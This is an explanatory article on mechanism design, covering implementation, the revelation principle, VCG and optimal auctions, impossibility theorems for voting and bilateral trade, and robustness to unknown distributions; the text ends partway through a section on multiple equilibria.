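# Mechanism design: choosing the rules of a game so that its equilibria have desired properties

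## What mechanism design is

Mechanism design is the part of economics and game theory that studies how to choose rules so that people pursuing their own aims bring about the outcome the designer wants. A government, for instance, may want a radio licence to go to the company that values it most, but who gets it depends on what the companies do, and they have their own aims and know things the government does not. In *Mechanism Design*, Eric Maskin (2007) calls mechanism design the "engineering" side of economic theory. Most economists start from an existing institution and try to explain or predict its results, whereas a mechanism designer starts from a desired result and asks whether any institution would produce it.

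*Introduction to mechanism design and implementation* (Maskin, 2019) begins with a parent who wants to divide a cake between two children, Alice and Bob, so that each thinks he or she has at least half. If the children saw the cake as the parent does, the parent could cut it down the middle. But a cut that looks even to the parent may look to Bob like a bigger piece for Alice, so the parent doesn't know which divisions are fair. The old solution is to have Bob cut and Alice choose. Alice takes the piece she prefers, which is at least half in her eyes. Bob expects her to take the bigger piece, so he cuts two pieces that he values equally and is content with either one.

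The parent's goal is a fair division. The rules are that Bob cuts and Alice chooses, and each child wants as much cake as possible. Fairness is not part of the rules or the children's preferences. The equilibrium is what the children do when neither could gain by acting differently, and it depends on the rules, their preferences and what they know. Suppose Bob knows that Alice cares mainly about the icing. He can then cut a small piece with most of the icing on it, which Alice will choose, and keep the large plain one. The division is still fair in the parent's sense, since Alice has the piece she prefers and Bob has more than half by his own measure, but the equilibrium has changed under the same rules.

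### Games, mechanisms and types

Leonid Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, separates two notions that people conflate in ordinary speech. A *game* consists of the strategies open to each player and the payoffs, which are numbers measuring how much each player likes the result of each combination of strategies. Cut-and-choose played by two particular children with their own tastes is a game. A *mechanism*, or game form, has the same strategies but attaches a physical outcome to each combination instead of payoffs. An electoral system is a mechanism because its rules determine a winner from the ballots voters cast. Hurwicz's example is the American election of 2000, where the outcome was George W. Bush and the payoffs were how people felt about that. A legislature can rewrite the mechanism directly, but it can change the payoffs only through the mechanism because it has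 no power over what people like.

A player's *type* is that player's private information, usually how much the outcomes are worth to him or her. Roger Myerson (2007) gives an example in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* with one seller, one buyer and one object. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer. These values are the traders' possible types. Each trader knows only his or her own type and thinks the other's two possible types are equally likely.

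A *social choice function* assigns the outcome the designer wants to each combination of types. For Myerson's traders, a natural one is "trade whenever the object is worth more to the buyer than to the seller". Under this rule, the object is sold in three of the four combinations, but not when it is worth $80 to the seller and $20 to the buyer.

### What the players will do

To know what outcomes the rules will produce, the designer must predict how people will play, and the field has several ways to do this. An example in Maskin's Nobel lecture uses two of them. An energy authority must choose one energy source for two consumers, again Alice and Bob. The world is in one of two states, and both consumers know which, but the authority does not. The authority wants a source that each consumer ranks first or second.

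| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's ranking | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
| Bob's ranking | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |
| Authority's goal | oil | gas |

The authority could simply ask the two of them for the state, choose accordingly if they agree and toss a coin between oil and gas if they do not. But Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she will always say "state 2". Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he will always say "state 1". The authority ends up tossing a coin every time and is right half the time. Maskin's alternative has Alice pick a row and Bob a column of this table, at the same moment:

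| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | oil | coal |
| Alice: Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Left is a *dominant strategy* for Bob, meaning that it is his best choice whatever Alice does, because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas. Alice has no dominant strategy, because she wants Top against Left and Bottom against Right. But she can work out that Bob will choose Left, so she plays Top. The pair (Top, Left) gives oil and is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In state 2, Bottom is dominant for Alice and Bob's best reply is Right, so the outcome is gas. The authority gets what it wanted in both states, even though it doesn't know the state beforehand and neither Alice nor Bob needs to care about its goal.

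Alice could predict Bob because she knew his ranking. When players know only their own types, the usual prediction is a *Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each player has a plan for what to do under each type he or she might have, and that plan maximizes the player's expected payoff given the others' plans and the player's beliefs about their types. Suppose a mediator asks Myerson's traders for their values, recommends a sale whenever the buyer's reported value is higher, and sets the price halfway between the two reports. If the buyer is honest, a seller who values the object at $0 and says so sells for $10 or $50 with equal probability, for an average profit of $30. If he claims $80 instead, he sells for $90 half the time and otherwise doesn't sell, for an average profit of $45. He does better by lying, so honesty by both traders is not an equilibrium.

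With the same numbers, the mediator's plan does have equilibria. In one, the seller always claims $80 and the buyer is honest, so the object sells for $90 whenever the buyer values it at $100. In another, the buyer always claims $20 and the seller is honest, and the price is $10. In both, a sale takes place half the time instead of the intended three quarters, and one side gets nearly all the gain. The rules don't determine which of the two equilibria the traders will play.

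### The design problem

With these pieces the problem has a short formal statement. Dmitry Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, writes a mechanism as a pair ⟨*M*, *g*⟩. *M* collects the sets of messages or actions *M*₁, …, *M*ₙ from which the *n* players choose, and *g* is the outcome function, which assigns an outcome to every combination of choices. Let *θ* stand for a combination of types (a "state"), *f*(*θ*) for the outcome the designer wants in that state, and *S*(*θ*) for the set of message combinations that are equilibria of the mechanism in that state. The designer has to find *M* and *g* such that

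*g*(*m*) = *f*(*θ*) for every state *θ*, where *m* is the equilibrium in *S*(*θ*) that the players play.

The designer is given the goal *f*, the range of possible states and the equilibrium concept, and has to find *M* and *g*. In the energy case, *M* is {Top, Bottom} for Alice and {Left, Right} for Bob, and *g* is the two-by-two table. The problem is hard because the designer does not know *θ* when choosing the rules, so a single pair (*M*, *g*) has to work in every state. If the designer knew *θ*, he or she could simply decree the outcome. In the Bayesian version, the players' plans replace *m*, and a player's plan specifies which message to send for each type the player might have.

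Hurwicz objected to the statement's assumption that players choose only from *M* and that somebody carries out *g*. Economists sometimes argue that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself because nobody gains by leaving it, but Hurwicz replied that this holds only for switches to other *legal* strategies, and a player may still gain from an illegal one. A bidder can bribe the auctioneer, and an agency can fail to pay a legally required benefit. Hurwicz called the game that includes such moves the "true game", and a mechanism works in practice only if the legal strategies remain attractive in that larger game.

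### One equilibrium or all of them

When *S*(*θ*) has several members, the phrase "the equilibrium that the players play" is ambiguous. *Partial implementation* requires that at least one equilibrium in every state gives the desired outcome, while *full implementation* requires that all of them do. Maskin's energy table achieves full implementation because each state has a single equilibrium, which gives the desired outcome. Cut-and-choose also achieves it if the children know each other's tastes. Alice can always choose a piece she values at half or more, and Bob can guarantee himself half by cutting two pieces he values equally, so in every equilibrium each child gets at least half by their own valuation.

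Mark Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, builds a game that meets only the weaker one. Two players each have a private type, 0 or 1, and each reports 0 or 1. Both get 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and both get −1 if only one lies. Truth-telling by both is an equilibrium, but lying by both is an equally firm one, since a player who expects the other to lie loses by being honest. A designer who needs truthful reports has achieved partial implementation here, but can't be sure the players will report truthfully. Ordinary double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both submit prices, have a similar problem. According to the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), they tend to have many equilibria, some with very little trade.

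Most applied work still secures only partial implementation. *Complexity of Strong Implementability* (2009), which uses "weak" and "strong" for partial and full, describes weak implementation as the most common concept but notes that it relies on players always picking the equilibrium the designer had in mind. Novikov also reports that partial implementation usually suffices when the designer is maximising something, such as revenue. This reliance on the intended equilibrium also matters for the revelation principle, the result designers routinely use to justify searching only among mechanisms in which players report their types truthfully. Whitmeyer, who calls it a "principle of optimism", proves that, under mild conditions on how a designer scores a mechanism with several equilibria, restricting the search in this way is safe in all environments only if the designer scores every mechanism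 by its best equilibrium.

The choice between partial and full implementation also affects which design is best. *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* (2024) considers a planner who can let players receive noisy hints about one another's types. These hints never strictly help a planner who is satisfied with partial implementation, but they can help one who wants full implementation, because a better-informed player may have reason to deviate from what would otherwise be a bad equilibrium.

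### Where the field came from

The field grew out of a 1930s dispute over whether central planning could match a market. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that it could, while Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises disagreed, and Hurwicz was frustrated that neither side had defined its terms. In 1960 he described a mechanism as a system for exchanging messages, with a rule that turns the messages into an outcome. In 1972 he added the requirement of incentive compatibility, that people should find it in their own interest to behave as the plan requires. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, credit him with separating the economic environment from the mechanism and with reversing the search so that it starts from desired properties. In 1961 William Vickrey analysed an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest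 bid, which makes it optimal to bid one's true value. John Harsanyi developed the theory of games with private types in 1967. In 1977 Maskin found conditions under which full implementation in Nash equilibrium is possible. Around the same time, Myerson and several others independently discovered the general revelation principle, which Myerson then applied to auctions. Vickrey shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1996, and Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson shared it in 2007 "for having laid the foundations of mechanism design theory" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The design of economic institutions*, 2007).

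A parallel theory developed in Moscow, where Vladimir Burkov and his colleagues began studying in 1969 how a planning body should set plans and rewards for subordinates who have private information. They called their work the *theory of active systems*. In the early years, the Moscow and Western schools did not cite each other. Novikov, who belongs to the Moscow school, dates Burkov's principle for eliciting truthful reports slightly before the first Western version of the revelation principle.

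### What kinds of evidence there are

Postlewaite and Schmeidler point out that the framers of the US Constitution disagreed more about which outcomes a given set of rules would produce than about which outcomes were preferable. Academic papers avoid this disagreement by specifying the mechanism exactly and assuming an equilibrium concept. Postlewaite and Schmeidler remark that theorists adopted Nash equilibrium because it was the "least flawed" prediction available, not because it was especially compelling.

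A proof can show that a mechanism attains a goal in every state, or that no mechanism can, but it assumes that players behave as the equilibrium concept predicts. Computation helps where nobody has derived a good mechanism by hand. A program searches through possible rules and returns one with a measured performance, but it measures that performance only on the distribution of types that the programmer supplied.

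Laboratory experiments test whether people play as the theory predicts. The experimenter assigns each participant a value and pays them accordingly, and so knows everyone's type and can count how often people do what the theory predicts. However, the stakes are small and the participants are often new to the rules. Mechanisms in use have real stakes, and their players have the time and motive to collude or cheat. But an outsider rarely knows what a licence or a school place was worth to the person who asked for it, so it is hard to tell an honest report from a strategic one. The Moscow school has relied more on business games, simulation and experience inside organisations.

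In the newest experiments, the players are language models or learning algorithms. Researchers can assign the players' values, as they do in laboratory experiments with people, and repeat a game thousands of times at little cost. The results are directly relevant to markets where such software bids or negotiates. They apply to the models, instructions and learning rules tested, and are evidence about people only where someone has compared people with the software.

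## Rules that make truth-telling an equilibrium, and what they cannot do

### The revelation principle

Nothing limits what the messages in a mechanism can be, so there are endless choices of *M* and *g*. Players might name prices, vote in rounds or pick rows of a table. The *revelation principle* lets us search only *direct mechanisms*, in which each player reports a type, and only those where honest reporting is an equilibrium. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) proves the principle in a few lines.

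Take any mechanism and any one of its equilibria. In that equilibrium each player *i* follows a plan *s*ᵢ, so that a player of type *θ*ᵢ sends the message *s*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ). Now put a mediator between the players and the mechanism. Each player tells the mediator a type in confidence, and the mediator sends the message that the player's plan prescribes for that type. If everyone is honest, the outcome is

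*g*(*s*₁(*θ*₁), …, *s*ₙ(*θ*ₙ)),

exactly as before. Suppose a player of type *θ*ᵢ could gain by claiming to be *θ*ᵢ′ while the others are honest. The mediator would then send *s*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ′) instead of *s*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ). But the player could have sent that message in the original mechanism, against the same plans of the others, and would have gained there too. That contradicts the assumption that the plans formed an equilibrium, so honesty is an equilibrium of the mediated version. The same argument works for dominant strategies.

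The game between the two traders in Myerson's Nobel lecture has an equilibrium in which the seller always claims $80 and the buyer is honest. A mediator who follows the recipe builds the seller's lie into the rules by entering $80 whatever the seller says. The seller's report then has no effect, so the seller has no reason to lie. But the outcome is no better than before, and a seller who values the item at $0 still fails to sell it to a buyer who values it at $20.

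The revelation principle is most useful for proving impossibility. If no direct mechanism achieves a goal with truth-telling as an equilibrium, then no mechanism has an equilibrium that achieves it, so a theorist only has to check this one family of mechanisms.

The proof shows only that the mediated version keeps the equilibrium it was built from. That version may lack other equilibria of the original mechanism and may have new ones. This matters in Whitmeyer's game, where both players telling the truth and both lying are equally firm equilibria. Whitmeyer removes the lying equilibrium by giving each player a third message, C, besides the reports 0 and 1. The outcomes attached to C make it better than a false report whatever the other player does, and once nobody makes false reports, the truth is better than C, so only truth-telling remains. No direct mechanism can do this, because it has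 only two messages, and the designer needs both to tell the two types apart and achieve the best outcome. A designer who wants to rule out bad equilibria may therefore need messages that nobody sends in the good one.

### Why honest bidding is dominant in a second-price auction

In Vickrey's sealed-bid auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the object at 10 needs to consider only the highest bid among the others, which is either below or above 10.

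| Highest rival bid | Bid 10 (honest) | Bid less than 10 | Bid more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | wins, pays 7, gains 3 | still gains 3 if the bid stays above 7; gains nothing below 7 | wins, pays 7, gains 3 |
| 12 | doesn't win, gains 0 | doesn't win, gains 0 | gains 0 if the bid stays below 12; above 12, wins, pays 12 and is 2 worse off |

In each row of the table, no entry is higher than the one for the honest bid. The same holds for any value *v* and highest rival bid *b*. If *b* is below *v*, an honest bid earns a profit of *v* − *b*, and no other bid can earn more because the bidder's own bid doesn't set the price. If *b* is above *v*, the bidder can win only at a loss. If they are equal, the bidder gains nothing by winning or losing. Honest bidding is therefore a dominant strategy. However, the auction has other equilibria, and people in laboratory experiments often bid above their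 value.

In an auction where the winner pays their own bid, the same bidder would have to bid below 10, and how far below depends on a guess about the rivals.

### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended Vickrey's idea in the early 1970s to almost any decision in which players can pay money. The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism* asks every player *j* for the value *v*ⱼ(*x*) of each possible outcome *x*, and picks the outcome *x*\* with the highest total. Player *i* then pays

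*p*ᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*x*) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*x*\*).

The left-hand sum is what the other players could have had without *i*, and the right-hand sum is what they do have. The payment is therefore the loss that *i*'s presence causes them.

Suppose a seller has two identical units, and three bidders each want one, valuing it at 10, 7 and 4. The units go to the bidders with values of 10 and 7.

| Bidder's value | Others' total without this bidder | Others' total with this bidder | Payment |
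|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 7 | 4 |
| 7 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 + 7 = 17 | 17 | 0 |

Both winners pay 4, since each keeps a unit from the bidder who values it at 4. With *k* units, every winner pays the (*k*+1)st-highest value, so with one unit the rule is the second-price auction (Hartline 2026, *Robustness in Mechanism Design*). Charging each winner the next bid below their own would give the top bidder a reason to underbid. With a value of 10, that bidder would pay 7 by bidding truthfully, but could bid 5, still win a unit and pay only 4.

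The formula makes honesty dominant because *i*'s payoff, which is *i*'s own value for *x*\* minus the payment, equals everybody's total value for *x*\* minus an amount that *i*'s report cannot affect. So *i* wants the mechanism to choose the outcome with the highest true total. The mechanism chooses the highest reported total, and an honest report makes *i*'s part of that total correct. Honesty remains dominant if the designer replaces the left-hand sum with any other amount that doesn't depend on *i*'s report. Economists call this wider family *Groves schemes*.

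### The auction that earns the most

VCG gives the object to whoever values it most, but a seller may care more about revenue. Hartline points out that total value is an unusual goal because one set of rules maximizes it for every combination of values. The rules that maximize revenue, however, depend on how likely the different values are.

Myerson solved this problem for a seller who knows the distribution of each bidder's value. Write *F*(*v*) for the probability that a bidder's value is at most *v*, and *f*(*v*) for the density at *v*. The bidder's *virtual value* is

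*ψ*(*v*) = *v* − (1 − *F*(*v*)) / *f*(*v*).

In *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions* (1989), Bulow and Roberts showed that a bidder's virtual value is the marginal revenue of an ordinary monopolist. A shop that lowers its price a little earns the new price from each customer it gains, but it also gives a discount to everyone who would have bought anyway. The fraction in the formula is the total discount divided by the number of new customers. Myerson proved that if bidders with the lowest possible values expect no profit, the seller's expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of whoever gets the object. The seller should therefore sell to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keep the object if every virtual value is below the seller's own valuation.

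For values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, *F*(*v*) = *v* and *f*(*v*) = 1, so the virtual value is 2*v* − 1. It is positive only above 1/2. A seller with no use for the object should therefore run a second-price auction with a *reserve price* of 1/2, below which the object stays unsold. With two bidders, the revenue comes from these cases:

| Values above 1/2 | Probability | Average price | Contribution to revenue |
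|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| neither | 1/4 | no sale | 0 |

Total expected revenue is 5/12, or about 0.42. Without a reserve, the price is the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3, so the reserve raises revenue by a quarter. But a quarter of the time, the reserve also leaves the object with a seller who has no use for it.

Myerson's result has two other consequences. The first is that two auction formats earn the same average revenue if the same bidder wins in each case and the lowest types expect the same payoff. For example, if the winner pays his or her own bid, each of the two uniform bidders offers half of his or her value in equilibrium, and the average price is again 1/3. The second is that the best auction may favour a weaker bidder. Suppose one bidder's value lies uniformly between 0 and 100 and another's between 0 and 60. Their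 virtual values are 2*v* − 100 and 2*v* − 60, so a value of 55 from the weaker bidder beats a value of 70 from the stronger one. This handicap stops the stronger bidder from winning at a low price.

These calculations require virtual values that rise with values, a condition called *regularity*. Where it fails, Myerson's solution treats whole ranges of values alike.

### Voting, where no rule of this kind exists

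VCG relies on payments, which elections don't have. Suppose five voters choose among A, B and C by simple plurality, with ties going to the earlier letter. Two voters rank A first, two rank B first, and the fifth prefers C to B and B to A. If everyone votes honestly, A and B tie and A wins. The fifth voter does better by voting for B, which then wins outright.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*. If at least three candidates can win, voters may rank them in any order, and chance plays no part, then the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which one particular voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins. Gibbard also proved that a mechanism, whatever kind of message it uses, can give every player a dominant strategy for every possible ranking only if it is a dictatorship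 or has at most two outcomes. In Maskin's energy example, Alice had no dominant strategy in state 1, and the theorem shows that a different table could not have provided dominant strategies for all rankings without making Alice or Bob a dictator.

A designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion in three ways. The first is to settle for a weaker kind of equilibrium, as Maskin did. The second is to use chance. Drawing one ballot at random and following it is strategy-proof, for example, but may let someone with very unusual tastes decide. The third is to work where people's preferences are known to take a restricted form. VCG is possible because every player likes money and values it at the same rate in every outcome. Without money, a similar restriction sometimes makes a strategy-proof rule possible. Suppose five neighbours must fix a shared budget, and each has an ideal amount and likes a budget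 less the further it is above or below that ideal. If the ideals are 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90, choosing the median gives 30. The neighbour who wants 60 cannot raise the budget by exaggerating, since the median stays at 30, and claiming less than 30 would only lower it. Novikov matches this family of rules with the "active expertise" mechanisms of Burkov's Moscow school.

The theorem shows only that some voter, in some situation, could gain by misreporting. It does not show how often such situations arise or whether voters know enough to exploit them.

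### Money that doesn't balance

Payments can fail to keep people honest if the money is returned to them in amounts that depend on their reports. In the example with two units, the bidders paid 8 in total, which is fine if there is a seller to receive it. Suppose instead that the three bidders are flatmates who jointly own two parking spaces and share the 8 equally. The flatmate with a value of 4 gets 2.67, but could claim 6.9 instead, which would raise both payments to 6.9 and his or her own share to 4.6.

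When a buyer and a seller trade under VCG, the mechanism runs a deficit instead of a surplus. The buyer pays what the object is worth to the seller, and the seller receives what it is worth to the buyer. If it is worth $0 to the seller and $100 to the buyer, the buyer pays nothing, the seller receives $100, and someone else has to supply the money.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) credits Vickrey with showing that no mechanism for trade can combine dominant-strategy honesty, efficiency and freedom from outside subsidies. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed an efficient mechanism whose payments balance by requiring honesty only in Bayesian equilibrium. But a trader who already knows his or her own value may expect to lose by taking part in their mechanism, and would then prefer not to. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that,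 in general, no mechanism can be efficient, balance its payments and also leave every type willing to participate.

In the example where the seller values the item at $0 or $80 and the buyer values it at $20 or $100, efficiency requires a sale unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20.

- A seller with a value of $80 sells half the time, and so must receive at least $40 on average to be willing to take part. A seller with a value of $0 can pretend to be that seller and pocket the $40. To keep this seller honest, the mechanism must offer an expected profit of at least $40.
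- A buyer with a value of $20 gets the object half the time, and so will pay at most $10 on average. A buyer with a value of $100 can pretend to be that buyer, get an object worth $100 half the time and pay at most $10, for a profit of at least $40. Honesty must again earn at least as much.

Each trader has the more favourable type half the time, so each must expect at least $20, or $40 together. The four combinations of types create gains of $20, $100, $0 and $20, an average of $35. Because of their private information, the traders must therefore receive $5 more on average than the trade produces, and that money has to come from outside.

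Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that the same thing happens whenever the two ranges of values overlap and every value within each range is possible. The result can fail without the second condition. If the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, all equally likely, a fixed price of 2 is perfectly efficient. That price is no longer efficient once the values in between become possible, however unlikely they are.

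In Myerson and Satterthwaite's main example, the buyer's and seller's values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Efficient trade would create average gains of 1/6 but require an average subsidy of at least 1/6. Without a subsidy, the best possible mechanism trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. It completes about 56% of the worthwhile trades. The trades it misses are the least valuable ones, so it still achieves average gains of 9/64, about 84% of the gains from efficient trade.

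An ordinary bargaining game can reach this limit. Buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a seller with value *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.3 asks for 0.45. A buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48 and gets the object, while a buyer with a value of 0.5 offers about 0.42 and does not trade, although both sides would have gained from a deal. A mediator could collect honest reports and apply the same formulas, as in the revelation principle, but no mediator could do better without a subsidy. A profit-seeking broker who controls the market does worse for the traders, since the most profitable plan allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2.

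The theorem also bears on Ronald Coase's argument that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome unless transaction costs prevent it. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, describes the theorem as establishing that private information is one of those costs. The size of the resulting loss depends on the market. Hartline reports a 2026 proof by Liu and colleagues that the best unsubsidized mechanism always achieves at least half of the possible gains when the two values are independent. The loss shrinks as the number of traders grows. Preston McAfee's mechanism for markets with many buyers and sellers gives up at most the least valuable of the worthwhile trades, so if there are *k* such trades, it secures at least 1 − 1/*k* of the gains.

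### Wilson's objection

The uniform example assumed that the distribution of each trader's value is *common knowledge*, meaning that both traders know it, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson argued that game theorists could reasonably treat the rules of trading as common knowledge, but not one person's probability estimates about another's preferences. "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions", he wrote, would the theory approximate reality. Economists now call this the *Wilson doctrine*, and usually take it to mean that a mechanism's rules shouldn't depend on such details.

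An auction that Myerson devised in 1981 shows how much a design can depend on bidders' beliefs about each other's values. Two bidders each value an object at 10 or 100. Their values are correlated, and each bidder thinks the other has the same value with probability 2/3. The seller asks for their values and sells to a bidder who reports the highest value, at that price. Anyone who reports 10 must also accept a side bet, paying 30 if the other bidder reports 100 and receiving 15 if the other reports 10. For a bidder with a value of 10, the bet is worth (1/3)(−30) + (2/3)(15) = 0. For a bidder with a value of 100 who lies, it is worth (2/3)(−30) + (1/3)(15) = −15, which cancels the expected gain from buying at 10. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, in which the seller takes the entire value of the object and expected revenue is 70.

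But if a bidder with a value of 10 thinks the other is equally likely to have either value, the bet is worth −7.5 and the bidder won't take part. The auction also has a second equilibrium, which Myerson calls "unfortunate", in which both bidders always claim 10. The seller then gives the object away and also pays the bidders 20.

Myerson's auction for independent values is more robust. Bidders have no reason to lie even if the seller is wrong about the distribution of values, because the payment rule is still that of a second-price auction with a reserve. But the seller can still lose a lot of money. If the seller expects values between 0 and 1 and sets a reserve of 1/2, but the values lie between 0 and 0.4, the object never sells. Myerson gave the usual "garbage-in, garbage-out" warning about his own results.

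### Designing without knowing the distribution

One reply to Wilson is to keep Bayesian equilibrium but require a mechanism to work for every possible system of beliefs. Bergemann and Morris do this in *Robust mechanism design*, where a player's type includes beliefs about the others as well as a value. They build on Harsanyi's observation that a theorist can relax common knowledge by enlarging the set of types. They compare their requirement with *ex post* implementation, in which honesty is best for each player whatever types the others have, provided the others are honest. If players' values depend only on their own types, *ex post* implementation is the same as strategy-proofness.

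The two requirements coincide when the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of types, and also when players value money linearly and the designer can set payments freely. In these cases, a designer who does not rely on players' beliefs must use rules like Vickrey's. The equivalence can fail when payments have to balance.

Requiring strategy-proofness can reduce the gains from bilateral trade. Hartline reports that the only budget-balanced mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy and nobody ever loses are posted prices, where the mechanism sets a price, perhaps at random, and the two trade if both accept. When the traders' values are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the best price is 1/2. It yields expected gains of 1/8, which is 75% of the maximum, compared with 84% for the mechanism that relies on the traders' beliefs.

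Hartline's review covers a different reply, common in computer science. The designer chooses a mechanism without knowing the distribution, and judges it by the worst ratio, over all distributions in some family, between what it earns and what the best mechanism for that distribution would earn. Economists have more often judged mechanisms by their lowest revenue or by their largest *regret*, the amount by which they can fall short of the best mechanism. The choice of criterion makes a large difference. Consider a seller who knows only that a single buyer's value lies somewhere between 1 and 100:

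| Seller's aim | Pricing rule | Lowest revenue | Lowest ratio | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highest guaranteed revenue | always ask 1 | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| highest guaranteed ratio | random price from 1 to 100 | 0.18 | 18% | 82 |
| lowest possible regret | random price from 37 to 100 | 0 | 0% | 37 |

A seller plans for the poorest buyer to guarantee revenue, but for the richest to limit regret. Hartline prefers the ratio because it gives the same protection at every scale, which suits a platform that uses the same rules to sell cheap and expensive goods.

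By this standard the plain second-price auction does well. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved that, for independent bidders with the same regular distribution, adding one bidder to a second-price auction without a reserve raises revenue at least as much as setting the optimal reserve. Their proof imagines a seller who runs the optimal auction among the original *n* bidders and, if nobody wins, gives the object to the newcomer for free. This earns the optimal revenue for *n* bidders and always sells the object. Among auctions that always sell, the second-price auction earns the most, so with *n* + 1 bidders it earns at least as much as the optimal auction with *n*. In the uniform example, a third bidder raises revenue from 1/3 to 1/2, while the best reserve raises it only to 5/12.

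It follows that a second-price auction with *n* bidders always earns at least 1 − 1/*n* of the optimal revenue. With two bidders that guarantee is 50%, though the auction earns 80% when values are uniformly distributed. More complicated auctions raise the two-bidder guarantee to 52.5%, and no auction can guarantee more than 55.6%.

### The revelation gap

The revelation principle fails when the designer doesn't know the distribution. The mediator in the proof has to know each player's equilibrium plan, which usually depends on the distribution. In an example of Whitmeyer's, one player knows which of two outcomes is more likely to be right and wants the same thing as the designer. Letting this player choose the outcome works perfectly. A direct mechanism can't use that knowledge, because players report only their types and this player has only one possible type.

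*An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design* (Feng and Hartline, 2018) introduced the *revelation gap* to measure what a designer loses by using only mechanisms in which players report their types honestly. Hartline now defines it as the share of the best possible guarantee that the designer gives up, where the guarantee must hold in every equilibrium.

A buyer and a seller can toss a coin to decide which of them proposes a price, which the other can take or leave. A proposer who knows how the other's value is distributed does at least as well as in the best unsubsidized mechanism for that distribution. Each trader proposes half the time, so together they get at least half of what that mechanism would give them. Honest direct mechanisms cannot guarantee any positive fraction of it. Honesty would have to be an equilibrium under every distribution, including those where each trader is certain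 of the other's value. That makes honesty a dominant strategy, which leaves only posted prices. However the designer randomizes the price, some buyer and seller will have values so close together that the price almost never falls between them.

Other gaps are smaller. Suppose a seller knows only the value that one earlier customer, drawn from the same population as the buyer, placed on the object. Hartline describes a scheme in which the buyer must decide whether to pay 0.824 times that value before seeing it. A buyer who knows the population accepts if their own value is above 0.824 times the population's average, so the buyer's knowledge sets the threshold. For a broad class of distributions that includes the uniform and the normal, this scheme earns at least 77% of the optimal revenue, while no honest direct mechanism can guarantee more than about 65%.

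A designer could also ask the players to report the distribution itself and check their answers against one another. Whitmeyer shows that the revelation principle holds again if reports can include the distribution and the designer assumes the players will reach the best equilibrium. Hartline regards the success of such schemes as a fault in the model, since it makes the designer's ignorance irrelevant in theory. But the coin-toss mechanism also depends on what the players know. A proposer who misjudges the other's values will name a bad price, and the guarantee of one half no longer applies. The players still need to know the distribution even though the designer does not, and Wilson doubted that either the designer or the players know it.

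## When the rules allow several equilibria

Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction, but the auction also has equilibria in which the bidder with the lower value wins and the seller earns nothing. Suppose one bidder values the object at 10 and bids 0, while the other values it at 4 and bids 100. The second bidder wins and pays 0, the best possible result for that bidder. The first could win only by bidding more than 100 and paying 100 for something worth 10. Neither gains by changing only their own bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same two bids are an equilibrium for any values below 100, so the bidders can play this way without knowing each other's values.

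Both bids are *weakly dominated*, meaning another bid, here the honest one, never does worse and sometimes does better. If both bidders avoid weakly dominated bids, only the honest equilibrium is left. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) therefore treats multiple equilibria as much less worrying when players have dominant strategies. For many goals, though, no mechanism gives players dominant strategies.

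### Asking everybody for the state

Players often know things about each other that the designer cannot check. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, gives the example of a house renovation in which the owner and the contractor both know how many days the plumber failed to turn up, but a court cannot verify it. When all the players know the state, economists say they have *complete information*. The obvious approach is for the designer to ask the players to report the state.

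The energy authority could ask Alice and Bob which state it is, supply oil if both say "state 1" and gas if both say "state 2", and cut off their power if they disagree. If they prefer any energy source to none, it is an equilibrium for both to tell the truth, but it is also an equilibrium for both to name the wrong state. Suppose it is state 1 and both say "state 2". They get gas, which Bob likes least of the four sources, but if he alone tells the truth he gets no power. With three or more consumers, the authority could ignore a single dissenter instead of cutting off power. Then nobody can change the outcome by dissenting alone, so every unanimous report is an equilibrium, whether it is true or false.

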